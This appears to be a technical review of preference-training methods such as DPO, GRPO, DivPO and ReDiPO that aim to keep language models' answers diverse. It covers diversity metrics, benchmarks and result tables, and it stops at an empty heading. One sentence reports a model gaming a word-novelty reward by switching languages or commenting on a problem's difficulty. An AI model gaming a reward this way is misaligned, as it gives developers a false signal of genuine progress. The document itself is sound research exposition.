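# Training objectives that preserve output diversity during preference optimization

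## How preference training narrows a model's answers, and how the narrowing is measured

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and a user sees one sample from it. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers, and then preference training, which uses judgments about which of several answers is better. Preference training improves the typical answer, but it usually also makes repeated answers to the same prompt more alike. When most of the probability falls on one or a few answers although many would be acceptable, researchers call it mode collapse. Several research groups have proposed training objectives meant to keep the gain in quality and avoid the loss of variety.

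*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after post-training (everything that follows pretraining) on the prompt "Generate a random integer, uniformly between 0 and 10", using 1,500 valid replies from each version. The pretrained model's answers were fairly close to uniform, with a slight lean toward 7. Meta's own post-trained version answered 7 most of the time. Ten samples from a uniform source would contain about seven different numbers, while ten from the post-trained model would typically contain more 7s than all other numbers together.

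That comparison covers a whole training recipe, including SFT. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, isolate a single reinforcement-learning step on the model Qwen3.5-9B. When they asked the trained model for a random prime between 1 and 50, seven of ten samples were 23, although there are fifteen such primes. Across 400 open-ended prompts, the average number of distinct answers per ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65, while the quality score of a single answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04 out of 10. Their reward included a diversity bonus, but in groups of two answers their algorithm still ranks the pair by quality alone, so the run behaves like ordinary preference training.

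### From preference pairs to a policy

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. A reward model is a network trained on many of these pairs to output a single number R for a prompt and an answer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that answer A is preferred to answer B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2.

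In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained is called the policy, π. It generates answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training also discourages the policy from moving too far from a frozen reference model, π_ref, which is usually a copy of the initial policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to carry out the adjustment. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of K answers, and GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward. If four answers earn 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6 and the scores are +2, 0, 0 and −2, so the update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Some versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. Older algorithms need a second network to predict the expected reward,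 but GRPO uses the group mean instead. The reward can come from a reward model or from a checker, such as unit tests for code.

### The standard objective and its solution

RLHF usually maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer drawn from π, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over such draws. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy concentrates on answers to which the reference model gives low probability. The coefficient β sets how heavily the training objective penalizes this divergence.

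Suppose first that β is zero, and that answers A, B and C earn rewards 1, 1 and 0. A policy that gives only A and B has expected reward 1, whether it always gives A, splits evenly between the two, or does anything in between. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that putting all the probability on one of several equally good answers is already optimal. If chance tips the policy toward A during training, nothing in the objective pulls it back.

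With the penalty in place there is a single best policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*); the first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*. (Lanchantin and colleagues print the KL term of their loss with the opposite sign, but the solution they state is this one.)

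The target distribution is the reference model with every answer reweighted by exp(R/β), so a small β greatly magnifies differences in reward. If A earns half a point more than B, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 1.65 at β = 1, and by a factor of 148 at β = 0.1, the value Lanchantin and colleagues use in their own training. Equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. Where the reward encodes the preferences of a divided population, the reweighting raises the majority's odds to the power 1/β. A large β weakens this effect but holds the policy close to a reference model whose answers people like less. Many reinforcement-learning runs, including Gao and colleagues', now drop the penalty, which returns to the case of β = 0.

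Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so the awkward constant Z cancels, and the policy can stand in for the reward model. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r the loss is

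−log σ( β log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) )

Minimizing the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The loss contains no term for how common either answer already is.

Training data also contribute to the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favor responses to which the base model already assigns high likelihood, even among responses matched on correctness, so a perfectly estimated reward would still favor conventional responses. In a more specific case, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in model-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. But collapse is only a tendency, since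 the fine-tuning paper also finds combinations of model and dataset in which answers vary more than the target data do.

### Measures of diversity

The simplest measure of diversity counts unique items, which works well for answers such as names, where any two are either the same or different. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 10,000 random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. For each attribute, they divided the number of unique values by the number of valid outputs. The model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time.

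Diversity is harder to measure in free text. The usual measure is the share of unique words or short word sequences, which can be misleading. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through its training stages. On story prompts, the word-sequence score of one line of models rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as their wording became more varied, while the stories became much closer in meaning. *TokenRatio* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a variant of DPO had the lowest entropy and the most overlap between samples of the methods compared, but its unique-word score alone did not fully reflect this collapse.

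Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs of answers. Across 15 tasks, it fell from 0.32 for pretrained Olmo 3 to 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished versions. But the result depends on the method used to compare answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples for each of 790 factual questions and grouped them into clusters. Grouping by overlapping characters put all ten in one cluster for 40% of questions, and grouping by embeddings did so for 79%.

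*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical definition of difference. It counts two answers as distinct if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as a new answer. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which 100 were written for it and 1,000 were selected from real conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labeled pairs sorts the samples for each prompt, usually ten, into groups of equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the number of distinct answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers per prompt. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, it named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies that the paper prints, while eight people each named a different car.

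A count of classes says nothing about whether the answers are any good, which is why NoveltyBench has a second score, set utility. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p = 0.8. An answer earns its quality u_i, from 1 to 10, only if it belongs to a class not yet seen:

set utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) · new_i · u_i

where k is the number of samples, i runs from 1 to k, and new_i is 1 for a new class and 0 for a repeat. The fraction in front scales the weights to sum to one.

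The two sets below each contain four replies to a request for an African capital. Every reply has quality 8, so the average quality of each set is 8.

| Position | Weight | Set 1 | Credit | Set 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.339 | Nairobi | 2.71 | Nairobi | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.271 | Nairobi | 0 | Accra | 2.17 |
| 3 | 0.217 | Nairobi | 0 | Cairo | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.173 | Accra | 1.39 | Rabat | 1.39 |
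| Set utility | | | 4.10 | | 8.00 |

Utility also depends on the order of the answers. If Accra had come second in the first set, the set's utility would have been 4.88. A model that gave the same flawless answer in all ten samples would have a utility of 2.24 out of 10. Of the 20 models in the original test, the very small Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81 because many of those answers were poor. Gemma-2-2b, with 5.66 distinct answers, had the highest utility, 4.63.

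Both scores come from automatic judges and should be interpreted with care. Zhang and colleagues report 79% agreement between the classifier and human labels on 100 held-out pairs in the body of the paper, but 71% in its appendix. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that received a high utility score for car recommendations that were mostly variants of the Tesla Model 3 and the RAV4. When Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, a reimplementation in an open collection of model tests, replaced the quality scorer with a smaller one, GPT-4o mini's number of distinct answers barely changed (2.62 against 2.65), but its utility rose from 3.11 to 3.55. Sampling settings also affect the scores. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) took eight samples per prompt from DeepSeek-R1. Raising the temperature, which flattens the distribution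 during sampling, from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the number of distinct answers from 4.70 to 5.57. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the number of samples, the temperature and the judges all match.

For mathematics and code, where answers can be checked automatically, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If one model always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every attempt at every problem, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first stays at 50% and the second reaches 99.9%. Karouzos and colleagues report a smaller difference on the coding test HumanEval, where Olmo 3 Think beat Olmo 3 Instruct on single attempts, 87.7% to 81.2%, but lost with sixteen, 95.7% to 98.2%. Pass@k gives no credit for a second correct solution, so it measures the usefulness of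 variety more than variety itself.

Diversity can also fall partly because a model makes fewer errors. To check for this, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed embedding distance among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the fall remained, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding test. This means that most of the variety lost on HumanEval, as measured by embeddings, was among wrong programs.

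### Three baselines

A claim that a method "preserves diversity" needs a point of comparison, and papers use three. The first is the pretrained base model, which has had no post-training and normally gives the most varied answers. The second is the starting model, the checkpoint where an experiment begins, which has usually already been instruction-tuned. The third is the same starting model after ordinary preference training with RLHF, DPO or GRPO and no diversity term.

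The gaps between them can be large. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the pretrained model's embedding distance survived each stage of Olmo 3, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Olmo 3 line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | | | 93% |

Suppose a hypothetical new objective starts from the Instruct line after SFT, at 62% of the pretrained model's diversity, and ends at 55%, where DPO ends at 39%. Its developers could report the same run as a 41% gain over DPO, an 11% loss from the starting model or a 45% loss from the pretrained one. The diversity in the RL-Zero row came with lower accuracy, as those models solved between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, against 93% for Think.

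The table also bears on a dispute over which training stage narrows a model's answers. Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO because, in one chain of models, the share of questions with a single cluster of answers rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. On 200 questions, the last increase is from three questions to eight. In the Think line of Olmo 3, most of the loss came during SFT, which used reasoning traces from only two teacher models, and little diversity remained for DPO to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between their two lines to the training data, which seems the better explanation, since both lines went through the same three stages. An experiment that begins after SFT cannot recover the diversity SFT removed unless its objective pushes the policy to be more varied than the model it started from.

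The baselines are easy to confuse because of how papers name them. In Gao and colleagues' results, the "base model" is the starting model for their GRPO runs. The calibration paper also uses the label "Base" for Gemma-3-27B-it, which is an instruction-tuned model. Lanchantin and colleagues report the two comparisons separately. In the persona task, their method's best average gain in diversity was 30% over the Instruct model from which training began and 45.6% over online DPO, which trains on fresh samples from the policy as it is updated. The second figure is larger because online DPO had made the starting model less diverse.

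## Diverse Preference Optimization: pairing rare good answers with common bad ones

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method behind those persona gains, keeps the DPO loss and changes only how the preference pairs are chosen. Pairs for DPO are commonly made by sampling several answers from the model, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, regardless of how often the model gives either. Lanchantin and colleagues instead pair a good answer that the model rarely gives with a bad answer that it often gives.

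### How DivPO builds a pair

For each training prompt, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N answers from the policy. N was 100 in the main story experiment and 32 in the main experiment on general instructions.
2. Score every answer with a reward model or a rule.
3. Form two pools with a threshold ρ, a percentage of the gap between the highest and lowest reward in the sample. Answers within that distance of the top make up the high-reward pool, and answers within the same distance of the bottom make up the low-reward pool. Drop the rest.
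4. Take the most diverse answer in the high-reward pool as the chosen answer, and the least diverse answer in the low-reward pool as the rejected one.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose a model has to suggest a pet for the hero of a children's story. The table lists six sampled answers, each with an invented reward and the model's probability of giving it. In this example, the least probable answer counts as the most diverse.

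| Answer | Reward | Probability | Pool at ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loyal dog | 9.0 | 40% | High |
| A heron with a broken wing | 8.2 | 2% | High |
| A talking cat | 7.5 | 15% | |
| A tortoise | 6.9 | 5% | |
| A cute pet | 5.8 | 25% | Low |
| A pet shop | 5.0 | 1% | Low |

With ρ = 0, each pool holds a single answer, so the dog is chosen and the pet shop is rejected, as in ordinary DPO. The rewards span 4 points, so with ρ = 25% each pool extends 1 point from its end of the range. The heron is now chosen instead of the dog because it is the rarer of the two good answers, and "a cute pet" is rejected instead of the pet shop.

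The DPO loss depends only on ratios of probabilities, so the choice of pair matters a great deal. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, and either pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If an update doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 for both pairs (with β = 0.1). In the ordinary pair, the dog goes from 40% to 80%. Halving the probability of the pet shop frees only half a percentage point, so nearly all of the increase comes from the heron, the cat and everything else. In the DivPO pair, the heron goes from 2% to 4% and "a cute pet" loses 12.5 points, which leaves more than ten points for other answers.

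A larger ρ allows DivPO to choose rarer answers but weakens the signal about quality. At ρ = 50%, the two pools meet at a reward of 7.0, so DivPO could pair a chosen rare answer scoring 7.1 with a rejected common one scoring 6.9. That pair would contain almost no information about which answer people like better.

### Three measures of rarity

Lanchantin and colleagues try three criteria for the fourth step. The one that needs the least extra computation is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, which the model already computes as it generates text. Every additional token (a word or piece of a word) lowers the probability of the whole answer, so using the total log probability favors long answers. They therefore average the log probability over the tokens for the persona task. They use the total for listing five keywords, where length hardly varies.

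Word frequency is the second criterion. DivPO counts how often each word occurs in a pool and averages the counts over the words of each answer. Suppose a pool contains the keyword lists "witness, global, vision", "witness, global, truth" and "iris, border, satellite". The first two average 1.67 and the third averages 1, so the third counts as the most diverse. If "observer, worldwide, sight" replaced the third list, it would also average 1, although it means much the same as the first.

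The last criterion uses another language model as a judge. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, about fifty times the size of the model in training, receives the high-reward pool as a numbered list and picks the most unique entry. With a similar prompt, it picks the least unique entry from the low-reward pool. The instructions mention unique words, rarity and phrase structure, so even this criterion depends largely on wording.

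### Offline and online training

Offline training samples all answers from the starting model and scores them once, while online training keeps drawing new ones from the current policy. This matters more for DivPO than for ordinary DPO because rarity changes during training. If the heron becomes common, online training stops using it as the chosen answer and may eventually use its weaker variants as rejected answers, while offline training continues to treat it as rare.

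Online training usually gives better answers than offline training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared the two for ordinary DPO, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares answers with those of a fixed competitor, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO and to 83.1% with online DPO. Semi-online training that refreshed the sampling model only every ten updates reached 81.6%, so most of the benefit does not require fully online training. But in mathematics, the entropy of the next token fell substantially in every online and semi-online run. The offline run did not show this fall, though this may be an artifact, because the measurements used answers from the starting model rather than the model being trained. Entropy fell less on open-ended prompts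 than in mathematics.

The DivPO paper compares online and offline training only on the persona task. On that task, online training made ordinary DPO lose more diversity, while online DivPO beat offline DivPO by up to 9.14%, apparently in percentage points. The story experiments used offline training to reduce calls to the reward model.

### Random personas

In the persona task, the model must write each persona in JSON, and the reward measures only format, with 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else. Since all valid outputs tie, Lanchantin and colleagues put every one of them in both pools, so DivPO trains the model to prefer a rare persona to a common one. To measure rarity, they pick name, city or occupation at random and count how often each of its values appears. They also add pairs of a random valid output and a random invalid one to keep the format from deteriorating. The ordinary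 DPO baseline trains only on these valid-invalid pairs.

Over 10,000 samples, the average share of unique values across the three attributes was 24.07% for the starting model, 8.54% for online DPO and 54.14% for online DivPO with the frequency criterion. Online DPO narrowed the output even though none of its pairs preferred one valid persona to another. The "45.6%" gain in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point difference between online DivPO and online DPO. DivPO's share was 6.3 times as large. DivPO also made the most common names, cities and occupations less dominant, so the improvement wasn't limited to adding rare values.

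The starting model's 24.07% needs a correction. Only 45.5% of its outputs were valid, so its unique share has a denominator of about 4,550 instead of 10,000. A smaller sample inflates this measure because repeats accumulate as more values come in. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) documents the same problem in dialogue, where the ratio of unique to total words fell roughly in a straight line as samples grew longer. For C draws from V equally likely options, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the expected number of unique values as

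V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

If 2,000 names are equally likely, 4,550 draws produce about 1,790 unique names (39% of draws), while 10,000 draws produce about 1,990 (20%). The starting model therefore looks more diverse than it would if all its outputs had been valid. Comparing it with models that nearly always return valid JSON understates DivPO's gain over the starting model and overstates DPO's loss.

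Sampling at a higher temperature also made the starting model's names more varied, but its scores from a reward model fell sharply. DivPO avoided that drop, though the reward in this task is easy to earn because it does not require that a city exist or that an occupation make sense.

### Story keywords and full stories

The next task asks for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct supplied 6,000 titles, of which 5,000 served for training and 1,000 for testing. An open reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers, and in the evaluation Lanchantin and colleagues set the reward to zero if an answer did not have exactly five words. Diversity is the number of unique words in 16 answers to one title, so the maximum is 80. These are the results with the probability criterion:

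| Model | Unique words | Mean reward | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.1178 | |
| SFT on the best answers | 22.8 | 0.1752 | 82.9% |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1% | 26.2 | 0.1752 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 0.1645 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 64.6 | 0.1579 | 53.7% |
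| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7% |

The paper's main comparison is at ρ = 30%, where DivPO produced 74.6% more unique words than DPO with 6.4% less reward (both percentages here are relative). For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's answers relied heavily on "witness", "global" and "perspective", while DivPO used almost twice as many different words with a similar average reward.

The abstract's claim that win rates stay similar to those of standard baselines does not hold at the same setting as its diversity gain. At ρ = 30%, DivPO beat the starting model in 67.7% of comparisons, against 83.5% for DPO. The win rates match at ρ = 10%, where the gain in unique words is only 10%. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because differences of a few words may reflect little more than variation between training runs. At ρ = 1%, the pairs should be close to those of ordinary DPO, yet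 that run had five fewer unique words than DPO.

Mean reward also makes the higher settings of ρ look better than they are. At ρ = 50%, DivPO has a higher mean than the starting model but loses most direct comparisons with it. This is likely because of the five-word rule. Each answer of the wrong length scores zero, which lowers the starting model's mean considerably but loses it only one comparison. Part of the reward gain from any of the training methods probably comes from learning to follow this rule.

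The other two criteria follow the same pattern with smaller gains. At ρ = 30%, word frequency gave 43.7 unique words and the language-model judge gave 42.3, both below the starting model. At a similar reward of about 0.158, probability (ρ = 40%) gave 64.6 words and frequency (ρ = 50%) gave 55.3. The judge gave 56.9 words at ρ = 50%, with a slightly lower reward of 0.1545. The judge therefore had no clear advantage over a simple word count, although it takes more compute.

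To produce full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues gave each model's 16 keyword lists to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote one paragraph from each list. ArmoRM then scored the paragraphs as responses to the title alone. At ρ of about 10%, stories from DivPO keywords were more diverse than those from DPO and SFT keywords and similar in quality. At higher ρ, diversity kept rising but quality fell somewhat. The experiment shows that varied keywords lead to varied stories, but it doesn't test DivPO on story writing, because the DivPO model wrote only the keywords.

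### General instructions

The broadest test uses 10,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. ArmoRM again scored the training answers, but a different judge, GPT-4, evaluated quality by comparing each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The win rates below include AlpacaEval's correction for GPT-4's tendency to favor long answers, and the word counts cover 32 answers per prompt.

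| Model | Unique words | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 1,178 | 44.1% | 1,835 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 1,327 | 41.7% | 1,985 |
| DivPO, ρ = 40% | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 1,910 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

At ρ = 40%, DivPO produced 46.2% more unique words than DPO. The paper also reports a 2.4% relative improvement in win rate. This is a difference of one percentage point, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is safer to conclude that quality stayed the same. That is still a good result, since DPO lost 29% of the starting model's unique words and DivPO lost none.

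Longer answers raise the count of unique words but lower the unique share used for personas. Length explains only a small part of the gain at ρ = 40%, where answers were 12% longer than DPO's. It explains much more at ρ = 50%, where answers doubled in length and the win rate dropped by ten points. Lanchantin and colleagues also estimate entropy from the model's own probabilities. DivPO at ρ = 40% scored 284, compared with 127 for DPO and 316 for the starting model.

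The best threshold also depends on the number of samples. With 32 answers per prompt and ρ = 40%, DivPO's mean ArmoRM reward on a separate set of prompts was 0.1776, close to DPO's 0.1792. With 64 answers, DivPO's reward fell to 0.1442, while DPO's barely changed. A larger sample contains more extreme answers, so the rarest answer in its high-reward pool is likely to be stranger. At ρ = 10%, DivPO scored slightly above DPO for every sample size tested.

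This sensitivity suggests that DivPO depends more generally on the reward model. DivPO deliberately picks unusual answers, and a reward model is probably least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. ArmoRM did not penalize keyword lists of the wrong length, so the evaluation needed a separate rule. Every experiment that trained on a learned reward used ArmoRM, so the best values of ρ may not carry over to other reward models.

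### Rare wording and different meaning

All the diversity measures in these experiments depend on wording. Besides unique words and entropy, Lanchantin and colleagues report how far a standard compression program can shrink the combined answers, since repetitive text compresses well. Wording is a fair guide to content in a list of five words, but in longer answers differences in wording may not match differences in content, as happened in the Olmo 3 stories. Suppose half of a model's answers recommend a dog, in fifty phrasings that each have a probability of 1%. Every phrasing is rarer than the heron at 2%, so if the rewards are close, DivPO could keep choosing answers that recommend a dog.

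Tevet and Berant tested this kind of case in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). They asked crowd workers to write sets of responses with varied content, and then to rephrase one response five times while keeping its meaning. Measures based on word sequences gave nearly maximal scores to both kinds of set.

The same weakness appears when training rewards differences in wording. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares a reward for differences in meaning with a reward for word sequences that no other answer in the group contains. Quality scores were similar, but the word-sequence reward produced significantly less variety on NoveltyBench. In mathematics, the model often earned that reward by switching to another language or by remarking on how hard the problem was. DivPO's threshold gives some protection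 against this, because an answer must score well before its rarity counts, but it does not distinguish a new idea from a new phrasing. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026), the paper's version of DivPO changed the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench by 0%, −6% and −4% for three instruction-tuned models.

DivPO requires a pairwise loss, so it does not apply to GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues call this the method's main limitation. DivPO also draws all its candidates from the policy, so it cannot choose an answer that the policy never samples. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 3% chance of appearing among 32 samples. Samuel and colleagues take some of their candidates from the pretrained model for this reason.

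## Other ways to build or weight preference pairs for diversity

DivPO takes its chosen answers from the policy's own samples. Other methods take them from the pretrained model, human writing, deliberate redrafts or the output of a larger model. They also differ in whether diversity determines which answer in a pair is chosen or only how much weight the pair gets.

### Recovering answers from the pretrained model

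A pretrained model often still gives answers that its instruction-tuned version has stopped giving. These make poor training data as they stand, because they may ignore the instruction, lack the style of an assistant's reply or contain unsafe material. ReDiPO, the method of Samuel and colleagues, cleans them up before building pairs:

1. For each prompt, sample 16 answers from the pretrained model and 16 from the starting model.
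2. Have the starting model rewrite each pretrained answer in its own style, with instructions to keep the topic, stance and facts.
3. Discard answers that a safety judge labels unsafe, and answers with a reward below 85% of the starting model's average for that prompt. Drop the prompt if fewer than ten answers remain, or fewer than two from the pretrained model.
4. Compute each answer's marginal diversity, which is one minus its embedding similarity to the most similar other answer.
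5. Form pairs whose rewards differ by at most ε = 6 points, and mark the answer with the higher marginal diversity as chosen. Keep the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity.
6. Train the starting model on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose four answers about the pet in a children's story survive the filters, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Reward | Highest similarity to another answer | Marginal diversity |
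|---|---|---|---|
| A loyal dog | 24 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| A faithful hound | 23 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| A talking cat | 22 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A heron with a broken wing | 19 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

All the rewards lie within 6 points of each other, so any two answers can form a pair. In the pairs with the largest diversity gaps, the heron answer is preferred to the dog and hound answers. Fifty phrasings of the dog answer would all score low, however improbable each one was, because each would have a close neighbor. But if two of the 32 samples mentioned a heron, both would also score low, even if herons were still rare.

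DivPO pairs a good answer with a bad one, while ReDiPO's pairs are meant to differ mainly in diversity. But ReDiPO's bound on the quality difference is loose. In the example, the heron scores 5 points below the dog, so under the Bradley–Terry formula annotators would prefer the dog 99% of the time. That percentage should not be taken literally, because Samuel and colleagues chose ε to suit the spread of their reward model's scores, but some chosen answers are probably worse than the rejected answers they are paired with.

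For Llama-3.1-8B, the reward cutoff discarded 59% of the answers that had passed the safety check, and only 1,925 of about 5,500 prompts supplied any pairs after filtering. The prompts came from a public collection of brainstorming, creative-writing and open question-answering tasks.

The table compares ReDiPO with the pretrained model, the starting model and ordinary DPO. MTBench is a judge's score from 1 to 10 for multi-turn conversations, and Arena-Hard compares the model's answers to difficult prompts with GPT-4o's. HarmBench is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, so lower is better.

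| Model | Distinct answers (of 10) | MTBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** pretrained | 8.78 | 5.48 | 34.9% | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| Starting model | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| DPO | 2.56 | 7.11 | 81.3% | 28.2% | 6.3% |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 81.2% | 28.5% | 2.9% |
| **OLMo-3-7B** pretrained | 8.17 | 5.01 | 22.9% | 14.6% | 55.4% |
| Starting model | 5.57 | 6.92 | 82.3% | 14.0% | 10.4% |
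| DPO | 5.17 | 6.70 | 81.9% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| ReDiPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 84.3% | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| **LLaMA-3.1-8B** pretrained | 8.79 | 4.38 | 8.9% | 13.4% | 52.5% |
| Starting model | 5.16 | 6.48 | 74.3% | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| DPO | 3.67 | 6.46 | 64.5% | 18.3% | 36.7% |
| ReDiPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 68.4% | 18.6% | 19.2% |

ReDiPO raised the number of distinct answers by 134%, 33% and 44% over the starting models. Qwen3-4B's increase is so large mainly because it started so low. ReDiPO recovered 55% of the gap between the starting model and the pretrained one for Qwen, 72% for OLMo and 62% for LLaMA. Prompting the starting models to be original was much less effective, producing 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21 distinct answers.

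The clearest declines were six points on IFEval for LLaMA and 0.41 on MTBench for Qwen. Fewer harmful requests succeeded on all three models, although each reduction is within the margin of error. NoveltyBench measured diversity at a temperature of 1.0, while IFEval, Arena-Hard and HarmBench used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The results therefore show that the model's default answer stayed about as good and as safe, but they are weaker evidence about the rarer answers that account for the gain in diversity. Samuel and colleagues do not report NoveltyBench's set utility, which would have measured the quality of those answers.

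### What the pretrained answers contribute

Samuel and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline one at a time on OLMo-3-7B. Replacing the pairs selected for marginal diversity with random pairs reduced the number of distinct answers from 7.43 to 5.76, close to the starting model's 5.57. Skipping the rewriting step reduced it to 6.64. Dropping the reward cutoff or the bound ε had little effect on diversity (7.21 and 7.18), and these differences are small enough to be noise in single runs. Both changes lowered the quality scores slightly. Tightening ε from 6 to 1 reduced the number of distinct answers to 6.93 and raised MTBench from 6.96 to 7.13.

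None of these runs leaves out the pretrained model's answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recovered answers and how much from choosing better among answers the starting model already gives. A check of the rewriting step suggests that it preserves content from the pretrained model. One author compared 30 rewrites per model with the originals and found the topic fully or partly preserved in 87% of cases for LLaMA, 93% for OLMo and 70% for Qwen. Some of Qwen's pretrained outputs were empty or incoherent, which left nothing to preserve.

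On individual prompts, ReDiPO recovers some diversity, but some of the starting model's repetition remains. When asked to name a combat sport, the LLaMA starting model answered boxing eight times out of ten, and karate and judo once each. After ReDiPO, boxing came up four times, and wrestling and Brazilian jiu-jitsu also appeared. When asked for a monster in a game about a child lost underground, the Qwen starting model kept describing the translucent spirit of a lost child, while ReDiPO produced ten different kinds of creature, including a spider and an obsidian sentinel. Yet seven of the ten names still contained "Glimmer" or "Gloom", which are common in the starting model's names and absent from the pretrained model's. Rewriting in the starting model's style may bring back some of its habits.

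*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) uses instruction tuning instead of preference pairs for the same aim. It trains a model to insert marked passages in which its writing becomes more like a pretrained model's. Annotators rated the tuned model's stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

### Weighting pairs instead of choosing them

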